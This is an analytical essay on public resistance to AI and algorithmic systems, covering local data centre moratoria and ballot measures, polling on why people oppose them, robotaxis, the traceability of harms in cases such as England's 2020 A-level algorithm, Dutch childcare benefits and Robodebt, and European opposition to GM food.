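Some local governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one in their area. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in the next town, across the state line in Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, did much the same when developers approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, had received no proposal but banned data centres until 2031 because it was worried about its water supply. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists these cases among others, and Rogelberg quotes the project's finding that a rumour was sometimes enough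 to start a campaign. Once people have watched a fight elsewhere, they can therefore oppose data centres without a particular site to object to. But the councils could act only because they had the power to regulate the land.

State legislators have followed, filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposing statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing the country's first. In the spring, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul at first declined to say whether she would sign it, but by late summer she had launched a year-long moratorium on the largest ones. In Texas, where politicians usually welcome new industry, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the grid and ordered an audit.

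In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, punished their council for approving a large data centre by voting out council members. The same month, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure that requires the city to ask them before it gives large developments a particular tax subsidy. Escalent's *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026) describes the referendum as the first of its kind in the country. The measure came too late to affect the campus that had provoked it, which was already under construction. In June, Monterey Park, California, went further and banned data centres permanently.

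Nearly all of the 41 local measures of 3 November 2026 went against the industry, but their effects varied widely. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 in Ohio. Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio towns banned all data centres, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin town voted to require voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. Several of the Illinois and New Jersey votes were only advisory. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

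Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. That makes the landslide less surprising, because the most contested projects tend to reach the ballot, as with fluoridation. Mahoney's figure of 77% of voters against the industry is therefore a poor guide to national opinion, though a statewide poll in Ohio the month before also found 71% in favour of a temporary ban.

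The effect on other elections is less clear. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but by September Data Center Watch had found little evidence that the issue consistently decides who wins. In the weeks after the vote, some leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium.

### Bills, water, noise and secrecy

Electricity prices are the best-known complaint. New data centres can push household bills either way, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Take a grid that costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that customers pay 10 cents for each. Data centres then add 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If serving them costs an extra $100 million a year, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents, because more customers share the old costs. If it costs an extra $300 million, the price rises to about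 10.8 cents. In general, the average price rises when

ΔF / ΔQ > F / Q

where F is the grid's yearly cost, Q is the electricity it delivers, and ΔF and ΔQ are what the data centres add to each.

The evidence so far on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states with growing demand had tended to see smaller price rises since 2019. A study commissioned by the industry's trade association found no evidence that data centres raise household bills, and attributed increases to inflation, wildfire prevention and gas prices, according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026). But data centres have pushed up prices in PJM, the grid that serves parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic. PJM pays power stations to be available at times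 of high demand, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of those payments for 2025–26, or 63%, to existing and planned data centres. Matthew DeCourcey, a consultant who found no national effect, told Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, that he accepts the link in PJM. Residents of Ohio, which is in PJM, have better grounds for complaint than residents of most states.

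Complaints about water depend even more on the place. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres used 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, about as much as 600,000 Americans use at home. That is little for the country as a whole, but in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Cooling the machines in sealed loops instead of letting water evaporate uses less water but generally takes more electricity, so a developer who answers one complaint may make another worse.

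The evidence on noise is less systematic. Data centres' fans and chillers hum day and night, and residents of Chandler, Arizona, complained about one data centre for years before the city tightened its rules in 2022. Many noise limits use a measure of loudness that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a data centre can comply and still keep its neighbours awake.

Secrecy is the easiest complaint to confirm. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, partly because landowners would raise their prices if they knew a technology company was buying. In The Dalles, the city went to court to keep Google's water use figures from a newspaper, and released them only after a long dispute. Some states have since restricted such agreements. Escalent, a market research company, surveyed 3,417 people in 13 states and found that just 15% thought data centre companies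 a credible source of information on the subject, half the share who said the same of environmental and community groups. After what happened in The Dalles, residents would be unwise to accept a company's estimate of its water use without checking it.

Surveys differ on how much each complaint matters. In a January 2026 Politico poll, people named electricity prices and blackouts as the main drawbacks. Among those open to having a data centre nearby, support fell to 39% if it would add $25 to their monthly bill. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in which the effect people expected on their community's quality of life was nearly three times as important as price, pollution, jobs or growth. This result is partly circular, because people who dislike the idea of a data centre will naturally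 say that it would make their town a worse place to live. Their answer may restate their opposition without explaining it.

### Is AI the real target?

Some researchers think a worry about AI itself underlies the complaints about water and noise. On this view, people oppose the data centre as a visible proxy, partly because they cannot act directly on what worries them. A resident of Piqua, for example, can vote on a data centre but not on whether a laboratory trains its next model.

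In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant, a standard example of a dreaded technology since the first risk-perception surveys. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% in Gallup's polling, the level it reached in 2001 and 2005. In its published questions, however, Gallup (2026) described the nuclear plant as a way "to provide electricity for the U.S." and the data centre as a way to support AI technology. That wording could account for part of the gap, because everyone uses electricity and many people dislike AI.

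Researchers at the University of Virginia randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports that data centres met more opposition than nuclear plants, and that distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government explained this opposition better than worries about living nearby. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three facilities on their merits but judge a data centre by their view of the whole AI industry. "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," Maura Austin, one of the researchers, told Kutner (2026) in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*.

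The random assignment shows that people mind data centres more than the alternatives. It can't show that AI is the reason, because a data centre also differs from a warehouse in its demand for power and water and in the number of jobs it offers. The researchers did not randomly assign distrust of technology companies, and people may start to distrust a developer after hearing that it wants the field behind their house.

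Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. This fits poorly with the proxy explanation but doesn't refute it alone, since people may have had the same worry all along and only recently found something to oppose.

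Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. But 60% of frequent users opposed a local data centre, almost the same as the 64% of non-users, which is hard to explain if opposition to data centres is a stand-in for opposition to AI. Someone could still like chatbots but distrust the companies that own them, and so oppose data centres because of the technology industry and its well-known billionaires rather than the technology.

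The reasons opponents give also suggest that they object mainly to the data centre itself. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes a follow-up survey in which half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned their quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Worries about AI made up most of the rest. These stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a council that refuses a permit usually has to cite traffic, noise or land use. Campaigners who fear for their jobs therefore learn to talk about water, and people who answer surveys may repeat what campaigners say.

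A better test would describe the same building to everyone, tell half of them that it will run AI and tell the other half that it will store bank records. Some surveys come close:

- Escalent asked whether learning that a local data centre supported AI would change people's minds. It would make 26% more supportive and 25% less, while 43% said it would make no difference.
- Politico's pollsters asked some questions about a plan for more data centres and others about a push by President Trump to develop AI by building them. Support among people who had voted for Kamala Harris fell from 49% to 28%.
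- *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a survey experiment in Germany, varied the features of a proposed data centre. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this mattered a lot even beside large increases in electricity prices.

Escalent's result is the most direct evidence, and it suggests that AI makes little difference on balance. But people are bad at predicting how a fact would change their opinion, and those who said it would make no difference may have assumed from the start that the building was for AI. The Politico question changed two things at once, and Trump's name probably explains most of the effect, since support fell mainly among Democrats and undecided voters. The German experiment varied the building's owner but not its purpose. It shows that people also consider who is behind a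 building, which is half of the proxy explanation.

### Warehouses, wind farms and older data centres

Comparison with other buildings helps, because a warehouse is also large, ugly and full of lorries.

| Survey | Measure | Data centre | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salata Institute, November 2025 | Support, from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | Warehouse 0.61, car factory 0.57, petrochemical plant 0.37 |
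| Politico, January 2026 | Support nearby | 37% | Road or highway 53%, warehouse 50%, power plant or electric infrastructure 36% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Support in the local area | 27% | Nuclear plant 45% |

In the two earlier surveys, data centres were less popular than warehouses and about as popular as power plants. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the November survey, concluded that people judged them as they would any other big project. By August 2026 they were the least popular of the kinds of development in a poll for ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*. The polls' questions differ too much to measure the change exactly, but the Annenberg survey repeated its question and found a steep rise in opposition within four months. Water and noise problems can't have worsened that much in so short a time, and opinion of AI hadn't changed. News of other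 towns' fights is a likelier cause, because campaigns and moratoria were spreading at the time.

Wind farms show that a visible site can provoke resistance even when AI isn't involved. The political scientist Leah Stokes and her colleagues found in 2023 that 17% of American wind projects had met significant opposition between 2000 and 2016, although most Americans approve of wind power in general and wind farms aren't associated with unpopular billionaires.

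Data centres had opponents before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In December 2021, the council of the Dutch town of Zeewolde approved an enormous data centre for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Residents objected that it would take farmland and a great deal of renewable electricity. A local party that opposed it won the council elections the following March, and Meta abandoned the plan later that year. The dispute had nearly all the features of current American ones, except widespread anxiety about AI.

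Zeewolde was unusual, however. Northern Virginia lived with the world's largest cluster of data centres for decades with little trouble, and their taxes helped to pay for its schools. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* cites this as evidence that the present opposition is hysteria. But Zhang and Siddiki, in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*, report that even northern Virginians now resist new data centres, after decades of living near them. In the Politico poll, by contrast, 53% of people within a mile of a data centre would support another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. People near data centres are more likely to live in cities, where one more large building changes less, so the poll can't show that familiarity made them more supportive.

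The comparison with the years before 2023 can't settle the question, because AI changed data centres themselves as well as their reputation. A campus planned on a 40,000-acre site in rural Utah would need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Nobody proposed a data centre on that scale for earlier uses such as storing photographs. Residents who object to such a project may be objecting to its size, which is a result of AI.

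Local costs seem to be enough to provoke opposition, as they did in Zeewolde and with wind farms. Distrust of the technology companies probably explains much of the rest, including why data centres have become less popular than warehouses and why people campaign against them in places where nobody has proposed one. The evidence is weakest for fear of AI itself as a cause. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, finds that many people would accept a data centre depending on the drawbacks and benefits for their area. People who objected mainly to AI itself would probably be harder to win over with lower electricity bills.

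### Robotaxis

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are as visible as any building but have no fixed site or neighbours. In California, state agencies license them, so cities cannot refuse them. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that the cars got in the way of its engines, and activists disabled some of them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. That August the state let the two operators, Waymo and Cruise, expand anyway. Two months later, regulators took away Cruise's permit after one of its cars dragged a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

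People have also attacked the cars. A crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles set several on fire in June 2025. The Los Angeles protests were about immigration raids, so those fires are weak evidence of public opinion about AI. An empty car in the street is an easy target because people can reach it and burning it hurts no driver.

Unions have organised more conventional resistance because their members' jobs are at stake. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, backed Californian bills to require a human aboard self-driving lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In Boston, the union supported a proposal to require a human in every robotaxi. In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, dropped a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City after it failed to win enough support in the legislature.

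Residents who aren't drivers have mostly grown used to the cars. Polls by GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for robotaxis there rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. The research company J.D. Power found that 76% of people who had ridden in one were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of those who hadn't. Some of that gap exists because nervous people avoid robotaxis, but that can't explain the citywide rise in support. Cruise's departure may have helped by removing the operator with the worse reputation.

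People may accept robotaxis more easily than data centres because those who put up with the cars can also ride in them. A chatbot works just as well when its data centre is in another state, which may be why daily AI users are no keener than anyone else to live next to a data centre.

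## Traceable victims, and the systems nobody notices

People can see a data centre or a robotaxi, but much of the software that scores, screens and ranks people has very low traceability, which is how easily victims can tell what harmed them and who was responsible. Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, applied for a job just before one in the morning and was rejected at 1:50. The timing made him suspect that no human had read his application, a clue most applicants don't get.

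### From harm to blame

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold developed the idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), which asks when American voters hold politicians responsible for a policy. They do so only if they notice an effect, such as losing a job or paying a new tax, connect it to something the government did, and can name someone responsible. A policy that changes the price of bread by a few cents has no political effect, because hardly anyone notices.

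One weak link is enough to break this chain. Suppose everyone notices a harm, a tenth of them connect it to a decision, and a tenth of those can name who made it. Then

share who can blame someone = noticed × connected × named = 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

*Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (Hamel, 2024) tested the theory on two American job-creation programmes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly and sent them government pay cheques, while the Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who did the hiring. Counties near the top for Works Progress spending swung about 1.5 percentage points further towards President Roosevelt's Democrats than counties near the bottom. Public Works money had no detectable effect on votes.

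That result concerns credit for a benefit, and blame may work differently. Arnold thought people try harder to trace a cost than an equally large benefit, so a harm may be harder to hide. Some evidence also goes against the theory. Hamel cites research in which governors gained votes by introducing a tax credit, although many recipients don't realise that such credits come from the government. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* found in two survey experiments that political elites responded to traceability but prospective voters were indifferent to it. But those voters were comparing imaginary policies, not trying to find out who had cut their benefits.

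Politicians behave as if traceability matters. Dynes and Fox (2020), in *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation*, surveyed elected officials in American towns and cities about a fictional councillor who must decide whether to turn a green space into shops. The officials were more likely to favour delaying the decision or handing it to a commission when his voters were split 51 to 49 than when they were split 80 to 20. They expected the losing side to blame him less if he did so. A public agency that buys a scoring system from a company can get the same protection from blame, even if it didn't seek it.

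### Forty-three disputes about AI

The broadest recent evidence on AI comes from Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", got 296 results, and added cases from the news and two earlier studies. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped at 43, when further cases revealed nothing new.

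They found five factors that helped or hindered a challenge:

- whether people could demonstrate the harm and attribute it to someone
- whether they formed coalitions and attracted attention
- what it would cost the institution to give way, and whether it had an alternative ready
- whether a court or regulator could enforce the demand
- how campaigners framed the problem, for instance as one person's bad luck or as a pattern

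Strength in one of these factors could not make up for weakness in another. A large coalition still needed somebody with the power to enforce its demand, and having a clear culprit helped little if the institution had no replacement for the system.

Four disputes show how fast an institution can retreat when most of the factors favour its critics. In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used an algorithm to allocate their first Covid-19 vaccines, and only seven of the first 5,000 doses went to medical residents, the junior doctors who were treating patients. The residents protested, and within days Stanford apologised and had people allocate the doses. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, which gave users tips on losing weight. An executive accused one critic of lying, then withdrew the accusation,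 and the charity shut Tessa down in June. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda in January 2021, weeks after launching it, because it had produced hate speech and the company had trained it on private messages without consent. The fourth dispute was over school-leaving grades in Britain, where the government retreated in August 2020.

In all four cases, the harm was immediate and people knew which institution had chosen the system. The institutions could also back down easily. A charity can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a state that stops using software to allocate care has to train people to do the work. A quick withdrawal may not be permanent, however. Scatter Lab released a new Lee-Luda in 2022.

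Mobley's case has moved much more slowly. In 2023 he sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a judge allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Pi and colleagues still counted the case as unresolved in 2026. They attribute the delay to the alleged harm being spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, with a supplier in between.

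The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was widely publicized, but no developer paused. Pi and colleagues record the dispute as ending within the year because it fizzled out without a concession, so a short dispute can be a complete failure. The harm was still in the future, so nobody could point to a victim, and the demand threatened the plans of a whole industry.

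These findings help explain how disputes end much more than why they begin. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied visible disputes. Their rules required an identifiable target, which excludes cases where people never discovered whom to blame. They also identified the factors from cases whose outcomes they already knew, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits.

### The A-level algorithm

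A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18 to get into university. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous, so Ofqual designed an algorithm to keep results in line with previous years. In larger classes it ignored the estimates and used only the ranking. For each school and subject, it worked out how many pupils should get each grade, roughly as follows:

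share in 2020 = share in earlier years + (predicted share for 2020 pupils − predicted share for earlier pupils)

The predictions came from the pupils' results in exams they had taken when younger. Take a class of 20 at a school where 10% of earlier pupils got an A*, the top grade. If the predictions are 15% for the 2020 pupils and 10% for the earlier ones, then 15% of the class, or three pupils, get an A*. If the teacher had estimated five, the pupils ranked fourth and fifth lose a grade, however good their work was. In very small classes, which were more common at private schools, the teachers' estimates counted instead.

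Pupils received their grades on 13 August. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and state schools fared worst. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, defended the system as "robust" and "dependable". Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government accepted the teachers' estimates instead.

The harm from Ofqual's grading algorithm was unusually easy to trace. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, and many lost university places within hours. They could easily find one another because they had gone to school together, and people knew that Ofqual had designed the algorithm for the government. Each pupil could also compare their grade with the one a teacher thought they deserved.

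The comparison seems to have been crucial, because the pupils had otherwise done well. About 28% of A-level grades were an A or A*, a record, and the share rose to about 38% under the teachers' estimates. England also adjusts grade boundaries statistically in ordinary years to keep national results fairly steady, and pupils seldom protest, since they have no second grade for comparison. In 2012, however, exam boards raised the boundaries for English GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds, between January and June. Pupils could see that others had got a better grade for the same marks, and schools and councils went to court but lost.

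Traceability was only one reason the English grades were replaced in 2020. Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days before the English results came out, which showed pupils that a government could be made to back down. Ministers also had the teachers' estimates on file, so they could replace every grade at once. Correcting past decisions in this way is unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. In most cases where the system had already been used, its owner left past decisions as they were. Employers, for example, didn't look again at the CVs their software had rejected.

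### One letter at a time

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to decide which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and the algorithm treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. Between 2013 and 2019, the authority wrongly ordered thousands of parents to repay the benefit. A missing signature could make a family owe the whole sum, often tens of thousands of euros. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Victims were promised at least €30,000 each.

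These families suffered far more than a pupil who missed a grade, so the size of the harm can't explain why Dutch ministers took six years to do what British ministers did in four days. The authority wrote to each family separately, at different times, and blamed the family. Parents accused of fraud had good reason to keep quiet, and their neighbours had some reason to doubt them. The parents couldn't see their risk scores or learn how the authority treated people with Dutch names. Until 2019 the highest administrative court also upheld the harsh reading of the law. Much of the damage came from that law and from officials who applied it without mercy, so a family that knew about the algorithm would still have found only part of the cause.

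Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI. From 2015 the government compared what benefit claimants had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, spread evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, averaging gave A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person then appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

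Robodebt shows the limits of traceability as an explanation. People knew which agency had sent the letters, and by early 2017 they were collecting their stories online under the name #NotMyDebt. Journalists and senators took up the cause, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on this method was unlawful. Before then, claimants who appealed to a tribunal had often won. The government would accept the decision for that person but keep using the method on everyone else, and other claimants couldn't use the tribunal's rulings because they weren't public. Ministers had also counted the expected savings in their budget. Under Pi and colleagues' five factors, the harm was attributable and the coalition visible, but retreat was expensive and for years nobody enforced the law.

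| | English A-levels | Dutch childcare benefit | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How people learned of the harm** | All on one morning | Separate letters over years | Separate letters over years |
| **What they could compare it with** | A teacher's estimate | Very little | Their own old payslips |
| **Whom the decision seemed to blame** | Nobody; pupils blamed the government | The parent | The claimant |
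| **Time until the government gave way** | Four days | About six years | About four years |

The victims' social position is another possible explanation. Politicians tend to listen to the parents of future university students and to distrust people on benefits. These three cases aren't enough to distinguish the effect of social position from that of traceability, because the people with the least influence were also the ones who got separate letters.

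### What hides a system

Many systems have affected far more people than the A-level algorithm without provoking mass opposition. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period covered by the lawsuit. American landlords routinely buy scores meant to predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant. In most American states, insurers may use a driver's credit history to set premiums. Social media companies rank the posts that billions of people see.

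A system escapes opposition most easily when nobody knows about it. Pittsburgh tested crime-prediction software for more than a year before a public report mentioned it. AI companies' internal use of unreleased models is even less visible. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations gave up consumer products, such as chatbots, sooner than systems they used to judge people, who often didn't know the systems existed.

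The American states of Arkansas and Missouri show the difference that advance notice can make. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nearly half of them suffered large cuts, and no official could explain why. The state replaced the algorithm in 2019 after losing in court. Missouri published its plan for a similar system before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to test the proposal on 1,200 patients and found serious errors, so the state delayed and revised it. Johnson and colleagues treat Missouri's plan as abandoned in time, but Pi and colleagues report that the state switched to a new algorithm by October 2024, with smaller losses of coverage than first feared. Missouri's early notice led to an improvement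 and no great revolt.

Even people who know about a system may have nothing to compare its decisions with. A tenant whose landlord uses pricing software, for example, can't see what the rent would have been without it. The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and for years it drew on private data from competing landlords. Johnson and colleagues say part of the software's appeal was that human leasing agents had "too much empathy" to raise rents. White House economists estimated in 2024 that such software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, though RealPage denies that it inflates rents. Tenants complained about high rents but had no way of knowing that software was involved until ProPublica reported on it in 2022. Lawsuits followed, and several cities banned the practice.

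Shoppers had the same problem with Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, until some of them compared prices. In 2025 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. Nearly three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. This gave shoppers the kind of comparison that the A-level pupils had from the start. Instacart said the differences came from random tests, and it stopped the tests within two weeks of the report, without street protests.

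Blame is harder to assign when an outside supplier provides the system. In 2021 a Massachusetts landlord refused a flat to Mary Louis, who had paid her rent on time for years, after a company called SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her. The landlord could blame the score, and SafeRent could say that the landlord had made the decision. Louis joined a lawsuit that SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. In Arkansas, the state paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while the outside body that had developed the algorithm paid nothing and could keep supplying it elsewhere.

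Finally, a loss may be too small to fight over, even if it adds up to a large sum. At $70 a month, a tenant loses $840 a year. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's formula for Medicaid care spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts, and no tenant would pay for that to recover $840. Larger losses can also go unchallenged when people are ill or tired. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, over software it used in deciding how long to pay for elderly patients' care, alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal against a refusal and that more than 90% of the appeals succeed. If those figures are right, a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that the software works. They wouldn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

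Reporters, lawyers with access to a company's documents, or groups able to gather many people's results usually uncovered these systems, rather than the people affected. Oregon had spent four years on a tool that predicted which children were at risk of mistreatment, and dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press article. The protests that followed such discoveries were mostly online. In Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases, people protested in the streets only over systems meant for a particular place, such as a city or a block of flats, which fits the pattern of local opposition to data centres.

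### Whether disclosure creates opposition

Most AI systems that are publicly exposed survive, perhaps because most never face a campaign. This suggests that ignorance is not all that keeps people quiet. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed a public list of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms and found 91, about 4%, in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. The true share may be higher, because they searched for words such as "termination" in a field that volunteers fill in. Still, 4% is far below the 60% in Johnson and colleagues' study, which looked only at systems that somebody had campaigned to stop.

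The 91 abandoned systems are also a poor guide to why organisations give up on AI. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them, and 85% were already in use. Chappidi and Singh then asked people who build AI systems about projects they had dropped, and collected 12 examples. Many had ended before anyone outside could object, mostly for reasons such as poor data, weak performance or lack of money. Ethical concerns came up in only three of the 12. The sample is tiny and made up of volunteers, but it suggests that public controversies make ethics and protest look more decisive than they usually are.

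Credit scoring is a long-running test of whether disclosure provokes backlash. American law requires lenders to tell applicants when they refuse them because of a credit report, and most people know that they have a score. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than a million complaints about credit reporting. People filed these individually about errors in their own files, and the complaints haven't grown into a movement to abolish the scores.

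In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and her colleagues showed 40 Facebook users which of their friends' posts the company's ranking had left out. Twenty-five of them hadn't known that Facebook ranked posts, and they first reacted with surprise and anger. Some had assumed that friends were hiding posts from them. By the end of the study most were satisfied with what Facebook showed them, and months later they were about as happy with the site as before and used it more actively. A sample of 40 is too small to rule out a small minority of users who might have campaigned against the ranking.

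People told about an algorithm may also leave without protesting. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which a chatbot made sales calls to customers of a financial company. When customers didn't know it was a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled human staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. These customers could just hang up, so they had no need to organise, but a tenant or a job applicant can't refuse so easily.

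René Kizilcec's 2016 experiment comes closest to the A-level dispute. He gave 103 students on an online course a grade that an algorithm had adjusted, with varying amounts of explanation. Students who got about the grade they expected trusted the process however much he explained. Those who got less than they expected trusted it less, unless he explained how the adjustment worked, and adding the raw figures undid that benefit. Disappointment mattered much more than learning that an algorithm was involved. That fits the protests of 2020, when pupils who had received the grades they hoped for had little reason to object to the method.

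Disclosure also has to reach people, and laws that require it often fail to make that happen. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so an applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it.

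## Organisers, trust and political opportunity: genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Between 1996 and 1999 many Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) food and British supermarkets cleared it from their shelves, while Americans went on eating it. Scientists make a GM crop by altering its genes in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The first large shipments to Europe included soya beans that the American company Monsanto had altered to survive its own weedkiller. Job applicants can hardly protest against software they don't know about, and GM food could have been expected to pass unnoticed too, because to most people these beans looked and tasted like ordinary soya. Schurman and Munro (2006) point out in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* that nobody knew of anyone who had died from eating them, and genetic engineering in farming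 had caused no disaster like Chernobyl.

The food was the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so its features alone can't explain why only Europeans rebelled. Some sociologists would say that features explain very little, because people resent far more things than they protest against. Few grievances are taken up by a group that can persuade people that a nuisance is an injustice, and that has enough members and money to keep going, allies in politics or the press, and an opponent it can hurt. On this view, the features that researchers find in case files are mostly the ones campaigners chose to talk about, and with different organisers, Americans might have filled town halls over AI search summaries and ignored data centres.

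An experiment that William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina published in 1982 lends this view some support. They recruited 33 groups through a newspaper advertisement to discuss "community standards". Each group heard that an oil company was taking away a man's petrol station on moral grounds. The person in charge then pressed them increasingly hard to speak on video in the company's favour, until it was clear that the research was a sham meant to help the company in court. Every group faced the same injustice, but slightly fewer than half resisted. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, concludes that people must first agree that something is unjust and then feel enough like a group to act together. That is why movements usually grow inside groups that already exist, as the American civil rights movement did in black churches.

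### Twenty years without a following

Schurman and Munro trace the movement against GM food to the United States, though many people assume it began in Europe. Two Californian biologists developed a technique for moving genes between organisms in 1973, and within a year scientists and citizens in several American cities were debating its dangers. In 1977 two activists in Washington, Jeremy Rifkin and Ted Howard, published a widely read attack on genetic engineering. A small network of activists and academics then spent two decades working out objections to the science, the companies and the laws on who could own the results. Schurman and Munro argue that there would have been no mass movement in the 1990s without this work.

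That is hard to test, and the activists they interviewed had reason to think their ideas mattered. The history is also a problem for the organiser thesis. For twenty years the campaigners had committed leaders and developed arguments, but they attracted only a tiny following, had no powerful allies and won no major lasting victories. Something else had to change before large numbers of people would listen.

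### How Britain turned

In March 1996 the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that a new form of a fatal brain disease had appeared in people, most likely from eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. That autumn, American shipments of mixed GM and ordinary soya and maize began to arrive in Europe. Food companies struggled to say which of their products contained GM ingredients, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid them.

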